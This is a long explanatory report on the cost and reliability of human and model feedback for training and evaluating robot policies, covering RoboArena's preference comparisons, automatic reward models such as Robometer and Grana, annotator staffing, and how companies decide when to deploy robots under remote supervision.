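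Some of the 11% could be mistakes. RoboArena's protocol has one person judge each comparison, so the project can't measure inter-annotator agreement or tell a subtle preference from a mistake. The written explanations help, because a reader can check them against the video. Having a second person judge a sample of the stored videos without seeing the first answer would help more.

The scores and preferences agreed in the other 89% of comparisons. Progress scores may be enough for a laboratory that only wants to know which policy is best overall, but preferences are more useful for training a robot to move confidently and stop when it has finished.

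### Who does the judging, and for what reward?

RoboArena's evaluators earn credits instead of money. Each comparison they run earns them one credit, which they can exchange for one comparison between their own policy and another from the pool. Other people run that comparison, in a scene the evaluator didn't choose. Groups without a robot can't earn credits this way, so several institutions agreed to sponsor a basic number of free evaluations.

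The exchange is fair in principle because testing other people's policies takes about as much effort as testing one's own. But if a professor's group earns the credits for tests that a student runs, the student benefits only indirectly.

The *RoboArena* paper credits 17 of its authors with evaluating policies and thanks five other people for helping. Split among these 22 people, the work comes to about 28 comparisons each, or 195 rollouts each including the extra ones for the reference ranking. The whole experiment would have taken 143 hours at the two minutes per rollout assumed in the earlier worked example, and would have cost $4,284 at that example's rate of $30 an hour for operator and robot.

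The real cost was probably higher, because evaluators repeatedly rearranged the scene and wrote an explanation every time. The paper mentions no payment to them, so the cost is presumably part of research budgets and not itemized. Another group that hired staff to collect the same data would have to pay for this work as an explicit expense.

Using researchers as evaluators also affects the labels. Researchers know how the robot works and can spot a bad grasp, but they may care about different things from the people who will live with it. One evaluator preferred a policy partly because the arm returned to its starting position after putting down a cup. Someone using the robot at home might not care, or might prefer the arm to stay out of the way. Several evaluators had helped to develop policies or methods in the test, though hiding the policies' names reduced the risk of favoritism.

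The choice of tasks can change the ranking too. Suppose policy A beats policy B in 55% of comparisons that involve moving objects and 40% of those that need a tool. If evaluators choose a tool task 20% of the time, A wins 52% overall and ranks first. If they choose one half the time, A wins 47.5% and ranks second. This could happen in practice, because RoboArena's strongest policy did well at sorting and moving objects but tended to lose at wiping and stirring. The formula that includes task difficulty can account for policies having different strengths, but people still have to decide how much each kind of task should count for a general-purpose robot.

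### RoboArena in 2026

Companies now compete on RoboArena's public ranking. In June 2026 the Chinese start-up Spirit AI took first place with 1,924 points, ahead of an Nvidia model with 1,881 (Feng, 2026, *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*). Nvidia also helped develop RoboArena.

If those points follow the usual chess scale, a lead of 43 means that Spirit's policy should win about 56% of its comparisons with Nvidia's. An 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even match would require about 500 direct comparisons. According to the essay on leaderboards, RoboArena's site marked Spirit's result as based on a small sample, so the order of the top two was very uncertain.

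The volunteer system also has many more policies than people to test them, according to the same essay, and some volunteer teams often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. Karl Pertsch, one of the project's leaders, wrote that the maintainers had seen "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" and had acted to protect the ranking. A site that collects technology posts republished part of his statement as *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (2026).

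Unfinished evaluations can distort a ranking if people abandon the ones that are going badly. If a policy would win half its comparisons but evaluators abandon a third of those it would lose, it appears to win 60%, which is worth about 70 points on the chess scale. Hiding the policies' names makes it harder to favor one deliberately, but may not prevent it. Owners provide the servers for their own policies, so an owner who also works as an evaluator could in principle identify their policy by noticing when their server receives a request. In 2025, Atreya and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't studied what dishonest evaluators could do.

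Paying independent evaluators would reduce the temptation, but it would end the arrangement that made the project affordable. A cheaper safeguard is to publish how many comparisons each team started and finished and give no credits to teams that often stop early.

### Open preference data

RoboArena also shares its data with other researchers, and released batches in August 2025 and February 2026. A snapshot from July 17, 2026 contains 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 rollouts, with preference labels and written explanations, according to the data company Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). The snapshot's license allows commercial use. If every session includes a finished comparison, the project has collected about six times as many preferences as the 2025 paper reported, but some sessions may be incomplete.

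These are true preference labels on physical robots, which few organizations share. But evaluators gave them to rank policies, and like most preference labels, they probably don't transfer well to another laboratory's policy. They may work best for training a general reward model, which a laboratory could then adjust with fewer labels of its own.

The 2025 experiment could yield many more labels without more robot time. Evaluators ran all seven policies on each task, which makes 21 possible pairs, but stated a preference for only one pair. If the videos of the other rollouts are good enough, annotators could judge the remaining 12,240 pairs. With one annotator per pair, one minute per judgment and pay of $15 an hour, this would cost about $3,060. The new labels would overlap a good deal because each rollout would appear in several pairs, as happens whenever a laboratory reuses rollouts.

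Some developers already use RoboArena's preferences to check their simulators. *MESA* (2026) found that its simulated tests ranked policies in broadly the same order as RoboArena, except for two in the middle. It retrained the policies on simulated data for this comparison, because the versions trained on real data succeeded too rarely in its simulator to rank. Nvidia cites a strong correlation with RoboArena as evidence that its simulator ranks policies as the real world does. *AnyRank*, however, describes existing simulators and video-generating models as weak predictors of results in tests as varied as RoboArena's.

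### Later shared evaluations

All of RoboArena's published comparisons in 2025 used the same type of robot arm. This makes the results easier to compare, but they don't measure how well a policy controls a humanoid or a cheaper arm. Evaluators' freedom also makes it hard to change one thing at a time. If a policy loses more often in Montreal than in Austin, the cause could be the lighting, the camera angle, the objects or the person judging.

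A single laboratory can control such details more easily. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran 2,331 real trials on three tasks while varying the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. They say that most studies run fewer than 15 trials per task. Their trials show under which of these conditions a policy fails, but they all took place in one laboratory, so they don't show how it would do elsewhere. They also produced scores, not preferences. *RoboDojo* (2026) tests several types of robot under standard conditions, also without asking people which rollout they prefer.

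*RoboColosseum* (2026) is the closest successor to RoboArena. Its Open Track combines pairwise trials on physical robots into one ranking, and can direct robot time to the pairs whose order is least certain, much like the active query selection described earlier. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) relays an announcement that the project has more than 100 robots in 140 environments, including humanoids and low-cost arms. As of November 2026, its partners planned to offer 10,000 hours of evaluation and publish every rollout, including failures. At two minutes per rollout, that is enough time for 150,000 comparisons, though only some of the hours will go to paired trials and people will still have to reset the scenes.

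Other projects avoid the resets by moving the comparison into simulation. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir et al., 2026) turns videos of real robots into simulated copies of the scenes, runs policies there and collects comparisons of the results from people online. This uses the third route, recorded video, and has produced far more labels than RoboArena's first paper. A summary of *RobotArena ∞* reports over 8,500 preferences on six policies. Annotators need no robot and can't break one, but they judge simulated contact and movement, so if simulated cloth slides too easily, many careful annotators could agree on the wrong winner.

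Real robots can also be tested without a human judge. On armnet's website, anyone can submit a policy and watch a two-armed robot try 20 times to press a green button and then a yellow one. The buttons spring back, so nobody has to reset the scene, and the device that holds them detects whether the robot succeeded. The newsletter that describes AXIS reports that a related project, ArmnetBench, has released 3,118 rollouts by seven policies on 12 tasks. Automatic scoring makes real-robot tests much cheaper, but only for results that a sensor can detect. For example, a robot that hits the button hard enough to wear it out gets the same score as one that presses it gently.

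## How much of the judging can be handed to models?

A sensor can detect whether a button was pressed, but not whether a towel is neatly folded. For tasks like folding, a laboratory can use a vision-language model to judge videos of the robot's attempts. This can be a general model, like those behind chatbots, or a reward model that the laboratory trains on some human labels and then uses to score the remaining attempts.

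### Asking a general model

RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method, showed a general model the last video frame from each of two rollouts. The model had to describe each image and pick the one closer to the goal, or answer that there was "no discernible difference." These answers replaced human preference labels.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on 500 pairs from each of six sets of robot recordings. When the two recordings in a pair differed in quality, the model picked the better one 55.5% of the time, only slightly better than chance. The method partly explains this result, because a last frame can't show, for example, that the robot dropped a cup on the way.

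In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 models, including two of their own, score progress in whole videos from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). They compared the results with 2,831 scores that a person had checked. Among the models they hadn't trained, GPT-5 mini did best, with an average error of 0.69 points. For comparison, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2 points if all five scores were equally common.

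GPT-5 mini had an advantage in this test because Lee and colleagues had used it to help create and filter many of the test labels, and the people who checked those labels saw its reasoning. It came fifth on the 1,000 test videos from RoboArena, where human evaluators had given the scores.

A person would have caught many of the errors at a glance. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to a rollout in which the drawer stayed shut and 2 out of 5 to one in which the robot opened it. It also gave full marks for putting a toy monkey on a towel when the gripper was still holding the monkey in the air. When asked to describe the video of the shut drawer, the model wrote that the gripper closed around the handle and pulled, apparently filling in what usually happens next.

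These general models date from 2025, and newer ones do better, as the results for GPT-6 Astra below show.

### RoboReward: a few human scores and many automatic ones

Lee and colleagues trained their own reward models on 45,072 examples. Human evaluators at RoboArena had scored 7,337 of them, or 16%. These scores are ratings of single rollouts, not preference labels.

The rest came from demonstrations, which nearly always succeed and so contain few failures to learn from. The researchers created failed examples by keeping a video but changing its instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short so that the task looked unfinished. GPT-5 mini checked the resulting scores.

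The larger of the two models had an error of 0.67 points on the full test, the best result of the 22. Its gain on real rollouts was modest, with an error of 0.77 on the RoboArena videos compared with 0.85 for the general model it started from. The automatic labels didn't contribute to that gain. When the researchers trained their smaller model without the artificial failures, its error on RoboArena stayed at about 0.80, while its error on the full test rose from 0.85 to 1.45. Much of the full test consists of failures made by the same recipe, so the full-test error may partly measure how well the model learned that recipe.

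The test also didn't measure how far two people would differ on the same video, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.77 is due to the model. Only one person checked each example, and the researchers threw out any label that person rejected.

Lee and colleagues' robot experiment is more informative. They trained an arm on two tasks using scores from different judges, then tested each policy 20 times.

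| Judge during training | Put monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person marking success or failure | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With 20 tests each, luck could explain the gaps between the person and RoboReward, but it is much less likely to explain the gap between RoboReward and Gemini on the monkey task.

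The person's judging also cost very little. Training ran for 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per attempt, so there were at least 86 attempts. At ten seconds each, marking 86 attempts would take about 14 minutes and cost less than $4 at the $15 an hour assumed earlier.

### Robometer: comparisons without new annotators

Liang and colleagues went further and collected no new preference labels at all. They gathered more than a million existing recordings of 21 types of robot and of human hands, then had software build comparisons from them:

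- A successful recording beats a failed one of the same task, and a higher human score from RoboArena beats a lower one.
- A recording that matches the written instruction beats one of a different task.
- A recording played forward beats the same one with part of it played in reverse, which makes the robot appear to undo its work.

For the new labels, people watched ten recordings from each data source and marked when the task was finished. This took at most two minutes per source, or a little over an hour for about three dozen sources. But the model also depended on earlier human work, including hundreds of thousands of demonstrations and the scores from RoboArena's evaluators.

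To test Robometer, researchers at three universities recorded failed, mediocre and successful attempts in new scenes. Robometer picked the better of two attempts 82.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for GPT-5 mini on the same pairs. The differences in quality were mostly deliberate, so the result is little evidence of how well Robometer can compare two successful attempts when one is only slightly gentler.

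The comparisons made a large difference. Liang and colleagues measured how well the model ranked attempts, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. The model scored 0.31 when trained on progress alone, 0.54 with automatic comparisons added, and 0.64 with failed recordings added as well. Failed recordings like the ones Encord's operators delete are evidently worth keeping.

In about 45 minutes of training with Robometer's scores, a robot arm's success rate at moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table rose from 20% to 85%. With scores from the smaller RoboReward model, it reached 55%. On a longer task, putting corn in a pot and then covering it with the lid, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward, which often gave full marks for handling the wrong object. Liang and colleagues did not include a human judge in this comparison.

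Robometer needed people only to reset the scene. This saves little labor, because whoever resets it can also press a success button after each attempt. Robometer's main advantage is that it scores every moment of an attempt, which a person couldn't do while the robot is moving. Automatic judging saves the most labor when a laboratory has thousands of stored rollouts or wants detailed progress labels.

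### Grana and GPT-6 Astra

Nvidia trained its reward model, Grana, on progress labels. The model receives a written list of subtasks, identifies the one the robot is working on, and estimates how much of it is done. If six of nine subtasks are complete and the seventh is half done, the score is 6.5/9, or 72%.

Cao and colleagues trained Grana on 200 mostly short tasks and tested it on 50 others for which it had no labels. Its typical error was 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1, 20.7% lower than the 0.227 of the strongest competitor, a version of Robometer. An error of 18% of a task is still large for deciding which of two good rollouts was better.

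For long tasks, Grana needs some labels from the new task. The table shows typical errors, measured in subtasks, after each reward model learned from 15 labeled recordings per task. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, received no labeled examples but used the same method of choosing a subtask and estimating progress within it.

| Task (maximum number of subtasks) | GPT-6 Astra | Best other reward model | Grana |
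|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit (3) | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Fire truck (9) | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Model airplane (9) | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Red car (10) | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Pupgo car (18) | 1.81 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Grana performed best on all five tasks, but GPT-6 Astra beat the other trained models on three of them without any labels. GPT-6 Astra also beat Grana when neither had labeled examples, with an error of 0.52 subtasks on the red car compared with Grana's 1.38. It identified the current subtask 87% of the time, and Grana did so 69% of the time. Using GPT-6 Astra to choose the subtask and Grana to estimate the progress gave the best result without labels, an error of 0.49.

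The difference in cost is much larger. Cao and colleagues put GPT-6 Astra's fees at about $38 for a 340-second recording scored once per second. Annotators in their study needed 1.5 minutes per minute of video, so a person would take 8.5 minutes and cost $2.13 at $15 an hour. GPT-6 Astra therefore costs about 18 times as much as a person, though scoring fewer moments would reduce its fees. Grana takes 0.16 seconds per moment on one high-end graphics processor, or less than a minute for the whole recording.

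The 15 labeled recordings are cheap too. If each airplane assembly lasts four minutes, labeling all 15 takes 90 minutes and costs $22.50.

Robots trained on Grana's scores did somewhat better than those trained on competitors' scores. They succeeded in 65% of tests at inserting a star-shaped piece, compared with 50%, and in 67% of tests at moving tubes into a rack, compared with 42%. These figures come from only 20 and 12 tests respectively, so they are weak evidence on their own.

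The effect was bigger in another experiment, where a small version of Grana monitored a robot assembling a toy tractor. When the robot got stuck or skipped a step, a second model predicted videos of four possible next movements, and Grana picked the most promising one. The robot completed 9 of 10 assemblies with this help and 2 of 10 without it. This use of a reward model doesn't replace human annotators, because no company would hire them to choose between predicted videos while a robot waits.

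### How fast is automatic labeling?

Mao and colleagues at LimX Dynamics report that their automatic system, ARM, labels over 400,000 samples in eight hours, "a >133× speedup over human baselines." But a person labeled 250 samples per shift in the same format, which would make ARM 1,600 times as fast. The figure of 133 matches ARM's speedup over Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model whose rate they give as 3,000.

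Even 1,600 is doubtful, because a human sample may cover more video than an automatic one. ARM makes 14.1 predictions per second, or about 406,000 in eight hours, so an automatic sample is apparently one prediction. If each prediction covers one second of video, as the model's sampling rate suggests, ARM processes about 113 hours of video in a shift. If a human sample is a whole towel-folding episode of 74 seconds, a person covers about 5 hours. On those assumptions, ARM is about 22 times as fast as a person.

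The labels seem useful. A policy that imitated all the towel-folding recordings with equal weight succeeded 62.1% of the time. When Mao and colleagues used ARM's scores to give more weight to the helpful movements, success rose to 99.4%, and the robot folded 32 towels an hour instead of 18. However, ARM learned to judge only this task, and people labeled the first examples.

### What happens to cost and staffing

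Suppose a company wants preference labels for a million pairs of rollouts. It records one new rollout for every two pairs and otherwise has the same costs as the laboratory in the earlier worked example. In one version, three people judge each pair. In the other, a reward model judges all the pairs and three people check a random 5% of the pairs. A full-time year is 2,000 hours.

| | People judge every pair | Model judges, people check 5% |
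|---|---|---|
| Recording the rollouts | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Human judging | $750,000 | $37,500 |
| Cost per usable label | $1.56 | $0.67 |
| Full-time annotators for a year | 25 | 1.25 |
| Full-time robot operators for a year | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The number of annotators falls by 95%, but the cost of a label falls by only 57% because recording still costs the same. Running the model would add only half a cent per usable label. At Grana's speed, one processor could score every second of the 500,000 rollouts in about 1,300 hours, at an assumed $3 an hour.

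This calculation assumes that the company accepts the same share of labels from the model as from people. A model that is right 82.5% of the time provides about 0.33 bits of information per label, compared with 0.52 for a majority vote of three people who are each right 80% of the time. The company would therefore need over 50% more labels from the model to get the same information, and the extra labels wouldn't correct mistakes the model makes consistently.

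If the company spends its original $1.25 million on the cheaper labels, it can buy 2.3 times as many but will need only three annotators. To keep all 25 employed checking 5% of the labels, it would have to buy 20 times as many labels and spend 8.6 times as much.

### The work that remains

Somebody has to label the first examples of each new task, but this part of the work has shrunk the most. On the airplane task, a version of Grana without earlier training needed 100 labeled recordings to reach an error of 0.311 subtasks. A version already trained on 200 other tasks reached 0.308 with only 15 recordings.

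If a model mislabels about 10% of pairs, a random sample of 400 is enough to measure its error rate to within about 3 percentage points, whether it has labeled ten thousand pairs or a million. Having three annotators label each sampled pair takes 20 hours and costs $300. But the company has to repeat the check for each task, and again whenever the policy changes substantially.

Random checks are a poor way to find rare failures. If a robot does something dangerous in one rollout out of 1,000, a random sample of 400 rollouts has a 67% chance of missing it. Reward models could help by picking out suspicious rollouts for people to watch. In a test on 100 recordings, Liang and colleagues found that the reward model Robometer detected failures with an average score of 0.81 out of 1, where missed failures and false alarms both lower the score. For towel folding it scored only 0.58. They also warn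 that it may miss failures unlike those in its training data, and may not detect problems with grip or force until they become visible. People with access to force sensors would still have to look for grip and force problems.

Judgments of taste are the hardest to hand to models. RoboReward, Robometer, Grana and ARM mainly measure whether the robot is getting the task done. In RoboArena, evaluators' preferences disagreed with their own progress scores in 11% of comparisons, so even a model that scored progress perfectly would predict some of those preferences wrongly.

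A model can learn to judge matters of taste if people first supply their preferences. Torne and colleagues trained a single reward model that takes the criterion in words, so it can learn about the same quality from labels for "speed," "fast" and "efficient." It can score any number of new rollouts for speed or formality. But someone first had to decide that formality matters when a robot sets a table, and another household may not care about it.

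### Will demand for annotators fall or rise?

The evidence that models could reduce the need for human judging comes from direct comparisons. Robometer outperformed earlier reward models with about an hour of new human marking, and Grana needed far fewer labeled recordings than a model trained from scratch. The job most exposed to automation is probably at Objectways in Karur, where workers note frame by frame how well a robot is doing. Each worker gets through about 21 minutes of video a day. Grana could score that much video, once per second of footage, in just over three minutes.

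Demand for human annotators could rise if cheaper labels lead companies to train robots on many more tasks, because people would have more checks to do. A company with 50 tasks that updates its policy every week, 50 weeks a year, would need 2,500 checks a year, one for each task after each update. At 20 hours per check, that is work for 25 full-time annotators, as many as it took to judge the million pairs by hand.

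Better reward models still benefit from more human labels. Increasing Grana's training from 15 tasks to 200 cut its error on unseen tasks by 35%. Going from 15 to 100 labeled recordings per long task cut the error by a further 15% on the airplane and 19% on the red car. Employers are also still hiring reviewers. In September 2026, months after RoboReward and Robometer came out, micro1 set out to recruit its 10,000 reviewers. But the industry is growing fast, so it could be hiring more people while using fewer for each robot.

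The evidence that each task will need fewer hours is much stronger than the evidence that the number of tasks will grow enough to make up for it. None of these studies measured employment. If total demand holds up, the work will probably shift from labeling ordinary rollouts to checking models, looking for unusual failures and describing what people want from a robot. Those jobs need more judgment than marking where a screw fell, and an annotator who is good at one kind won't necessarily be good at the other.

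## How does a shortage of feedback change deployment decisions?

A robot maker decides when to release a robot based partly on human judgments, such as how often people marked its attempts as successes and how often someone had to take over. A company with too few of these judgments can wait and collect more, release the robot only in a narrow setting where a few are enough, or release it early with people on call and learn from their interventions. Companies often combine these approaches. Telexistence's robots in Tokyo, for example, do one narrow job and have operators on call in Manila.

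### How long does waiting take?

Suppose a company won't release a robot until it is confident that the robot fails on less than 1% of runs. A robot that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the robot completes 300 runs without a failure, the company can therefore be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 1%. In general, after n runs with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

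The table assumes four minutes per run, including the reset, and the $30 an hour used earlier for an operator and a robot.

| What the company wants to show | Runs | Robot hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 5% | 60, all clean | 4 | $120 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 300, all clean | 20 | $600 |
| Failure rate below 0.01% | 30,000, all clean | 2,000 | $60,000 |
| A policy that succeeds 90% of the time beats one that succeeds 80% | 200 of each | 27 | $800 |
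| A policy that succeeds 95% of the time beats one that succeeds 90% | 435 of each | 58 | $1,740 |

The last two rows use the usual statistical standards, a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With 15 runs each, more than most robotics studies use, the policy with an 80% success rate would do at least as well as the one with a 90% success rate about 30% of the time.

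A good robot can easily fail the 300-run test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the company's limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. After one failure, the company needs about 473 runs in total, with no second failure, to reach the same conclusion.

Each new version of the policy also needs its own test, because training that fixes one mistake can introduce another. If a company updated its policy every week, the 300 runs would take up half of one robot's 40-hour week. A ranking like RoboArena's can't replace this test, because it only puts policies in order.

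More robots shorten the wait. A hall of 100 robots could finish 300 runs in 12 minutes. But the result applies only to conditions like those in the hall, so 300 successful runs on one type of table are little evidence that the robot will work in a customer's kitchen.

Choosing test conditions carefully also lets a company find out where a robot fails in fewer trials. Liao and colleagues had software pick the conditions that would reveal most about a policy's performance, which typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100. The company still needs the 300 runs, because the 3/n rule assumes that it tests a random sample of the situations the robot will meet.

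### Narrow settings

A narrow setting has fewer situations to test. Liao and colleagues varied the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, with three table heights and three camera viewpoints. That makes 1,089 combinations, and they ran over 700 trials per task to cover the usable ones. At four minutes each, 700 trials take 47 hours. If a company can fix the robot and its camera in front of a shelf of known height, only the 121 grid positions remain, which take about eight hours to test. A home has more situations to test because the furniture, lighting and people also change.

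Telexistence designed its robot only to restock refrigerated shelves with bottles and cans, a task that presumably takes much less feedback to learn than general shop work.

Entertainment may be another narrow setting. Alex Zhou, founder of LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand are actually working. He says customers bought most of the rest for entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). A robot that performs the same dance every day needs much less feedback than one that loads a dishwasher, though buyers may have wanted robots for entertainment regardless of how much feedback they need.

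Even narrow deployments can start very small. Agility Robotics, a maker of humanoids for warehouses, earned $174,362 and sold no robots in the first half of 2026. It had commitments for nine facilities but only three robots at its flagship customer, too few to collect much experience. Nexithon Technologies attributes these figures to the company's own filing. They don't show that a shortage of feedback held Agility back, since customers may have been slow to prepare their sites or doubtful about the savings.

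Humanoid Guide's *1X Secures Deal to Deploy 10,000 Neo Humanoid Robots* describes an agreement between 1X, which makes the Neo home robot, and the investment firm EQT to place up to 10,000 Neos in manufacturing, facilities management and healthcare over five years. 1X argues that a humanoid fits into buildings designed for people. A factory with fixed routines should also need less feedback than a home, but a hospital might not.

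### How many robots can one operator supervise?

A company that releases a robot early needs enough people on call. The share of an operator's time that one robot takes up is:

Operator load per robot = interventions per hour × minutes per intervention / 60

A robot that needs three minutes of help twice an hour has a load of 0.1, so ten such robots would keep one operator busy all the time.

Published figures allow a rough estimate for Telexistence. When it began mass production, the company said each robot could restock up to 1,000 bottles and cans a day. Slashdot and Outsource Accelerator report that operators step in about 4% of the time. If that means 4% of drinks, a robot at full capacity needs help 40 times a day, or 1.67 times an hour. NVIDIA, which supplies some of the technology, reports a lower rate of intervention, saying the robot restocks drinks unaided more than 98% of the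 time. Neither figure includes how long an intervention lasts, so the minutes in the table are assumptions.

| Meaning of the percentage | Interventions per hour | Minutes each | Load per robot | Robots that fill one operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of 1,000 drinks a day | 1.67 | 1 | 0.028 | 36 |
| 4% of 1,000 drinks a day | 1.67 | 3 | 0.083 | 12 |
| 2% of 1,000 drinks a day | 0.83 | 1 | 0.014 | 72 |
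| 4% of the robot's working time | Not needed | Not needed | 0.040 | 25 |

The ratio of 50 robots per operator sometimes quoted for this service looks high. At 40 interventions a day per robot, an operator with 50 robots would handle 83 an hour, or one every 43 seconds without a break. At 20 a day, it would be one every 86 seconds. The staffing figures also suggest a lower ratio. Rest of World, as quoted by Human Progress, mentions around 60 workers, round-the-clock monitoring and over 300 stores. If all 60 monitor robots for 40 hours a week, about 14 are on duty at any moment. With one robot per store, each would monitor about 21 robots. A ratio of 50 could still be right on a quiet night shift, in stores that sell fewer drinks, or if many of the 60 do other work.

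No operator can be busy all the time without keeping robots waiting. Suppose one person works alone, interventions average a minute, and calls for help arrive at random. With 20 robots, the operator is busy 56% of the time and a robot waits 1¼ minutes on average. With 30 robots, the operator is busy 83% of the time and the average wait rises to five minutes. These figures come from the standard formula for a single queue, which assumes that some calls take much longer than others. Fourteen operators sharing one queue would keep robots waiting much less. The acceptable wait also depends on the task, since it's fine to leave a fallen can for five minutes but not a pan of hot oil.

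The intervention load also determines how much labor the robot saves. Telexistence said in 2022 that each robot replaces one to three hours of human work per store per day, according to the South China Morning Post. Forty interventions take 40 minutes if each lasts one minute, but two hours if each lasts three, which could cancel the hours saved. 60 people on 40-hour weeks are paid for about 1.1 hours per robot per day, so part of the financial benefit probably comes from the gap between Manila and Tokyo wages.

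Homes are much harder for robots. The robot maker Figure reports that its newest model succeeded on 56% of attempts in 30 homes it had never seen, compared with 9% without training on human video. Figure counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety, according to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). If such a robot attempted 12 chores an hour and an operator took three minutes to fix each failure, each robot would take up about 26% of an operator's time. Even without breaks, one operator could look after fewer than four robots.

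#### Return on human effort

Operator load measures how much help robots use, but not what they achieve with it. Fleet-DAgger, a 2022 method for sharing a few human supervisors among many robots, used a measure called return on human effort, which in simplified form is the robots' total reward divided by the time people spend helping them.

A store robot that restocks 1,000 drinks a day with 40 minutes of human help restocks 25 drinks per minute of help. If training reduces interventions enough to cut that help to 20 minutes a day, the rate doubles to 50. Operators can also use this measure to decide which robot to help first. If a fallen can is blocking one robot's next 100 drinks and another robot is stuck on its last drink of the night, a minute spent helping the first robot will get far more drinks restocked.

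However, a company could raise the return by leaving failures unfixed. If operators fixed only 5 of the 40 failures, the robot would restock 965 drinks with five minutes of help, or 193 per minute, but 35 drinks would stay where they fell. A company should therefore set a limit on failures before it tries to maximize the return. It should also count the time people spend resetting scenes and labeling results. Otherwise, a robot with a large annotation team will look more independent than it is.

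### Learning from corrections and success marks

The argument for releasing robots early is that each intervention makes later ones less likely. The San Francisco startup Physical Intelligence, which receives Telexistence's data according to Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*, has tested a version of this idea.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that is first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many types of robot. It then practices one task at a time. People mark whether each rollout succeeded, and in some rollouts an expert operator watches and takes over when the robot makes a mistake.

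A second model, the value function, learns from the success marks to predict how much longer the robot will need to finish. Suppose it predicts 60 more seconds for a half-folded shirt. After ten seconds of work, the prediction should be 50 seconds. If it is 40, the robot did 10 seconds better than expected. If the shirt slips and the prediction rises to 70, the robot did 20 seconds worse. Software labels each action as good or bad depending on whether this difference passes a threshold. The policy trains on all the actions together with their labels. When the robot is working, the policy is given the "good" label so that it produces actions of that kind.

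A single success mark at the end can provide information about thousands of movements. These marks record success, not preference. When the researchers measured the results, raters judged several aspects of quality, but the researchers combined their answers into one success label. This keeps training simple but loses the distinctions that Torne and colleagues collected separately.

The table shows how much practice three tasks took. The hours count each rollout at the full time allowed and exclude resets.

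| Task | Practice rollouts | Rollouts with an operator ready to correct | Most robot hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 600 | None | 33 | 50% more items folded per hour |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 1,200 | None | 67 | 97% success |
| Assemble, label and stack cardboard boxes | 1,920 | 720 | 320 | Twice as many boxes per hour |

On two other tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, Amin and colleagues more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved failures, compared with the same policy before practice. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption. Some drinks may still have failed during the espresso run, since the success rate was in the nineties.

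In the box task, the robot practiced in two rounds of 960 rollouts each. After the first round, it completed fewer boxes per hour than before. A company that had budgeted for only one round might have concluded too early that learning from experience didn't work.

Operators' corrections also have limits. Amin and colleagues say that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts don't correct consistently, and that corrections can't improve subtle qualities such as speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and rely on the robot's own attempts for the rest. A company that saves only the data from takeovers would therefore lose much of what is useful. Their method also assumes that every correction is a good action, which may be too generous if operators often step in late.

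The experiment doesn't show how much the corrections contributed, because the shirt tasks used none and the box task always used some. It also isn't quite a test of learning on the job. Amin and colleagues call the practice "deployment," and the robot assembled boxes that a factory uses, but people still had to mark results, make corrections and reset scenes. A paying customer would be unlikely to accept 1,920 practice boxes and would more likely expect the company to have done most of that practice beforehand.

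### What five companies chose

The table separates the reasons on record from what one can only infer.

| Company | Decision | Reason on record | Inference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor Intelligence | Train on 100 robots in its own hall before release | To give its Sonny robot enough initial ability to enter the field | Factory customers would tolerate few early failures | Miami Herald |
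| Telexistence | Release for one task, with remote operators | Japan lacks shop workers | One task needs less feedback than many | Outsource Accelerator |
| X Square | Sell three-hour home visits | To collect training data in real households | The price is low in order to attract more homes | Rest of World |
| Gatsby | Clean homes by remote control | Being early gives it more training | Its robots can't yet clean a home unaided | Miami Herald |
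| 1X | Sell a home robot with remote help for difficult chores | It needs customers' data to improve the product | Buyers will accept an unfinished robot if a person can complete the job | Fortune |

Tutor is teaching robot arms to do factory work in a hall where people steer them, and it planned to start selling a robot called Sonny later in 2026. Co-founder Josh Gruenstein told the Miami Herald that the company built the hall "to bootstrap the initial intelligence" for Sonny. He didn't say how good Sonny has to be before release. As long as people steer all the robots, the hall produces demonstrations. To measure a failure rate, Tutor also has to let the robots work alone and have someone judge the results.

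Gatsby's approach has the highest operator load. If a person in Mexico steers the robot throughout a cleaning job, the load is 1, so each additional working robot needs another operator. Co-founder Aron Frishberg acknowledges that things go wrong and that precise hand movements are difficult. The recordings may be valuable as demonstrations in real homes, but they contain no attempts by Gatsby's own policy for people to judge. Gatsby could collect such attempts by letting the robot try one simple part of each job alone while the operator watches.

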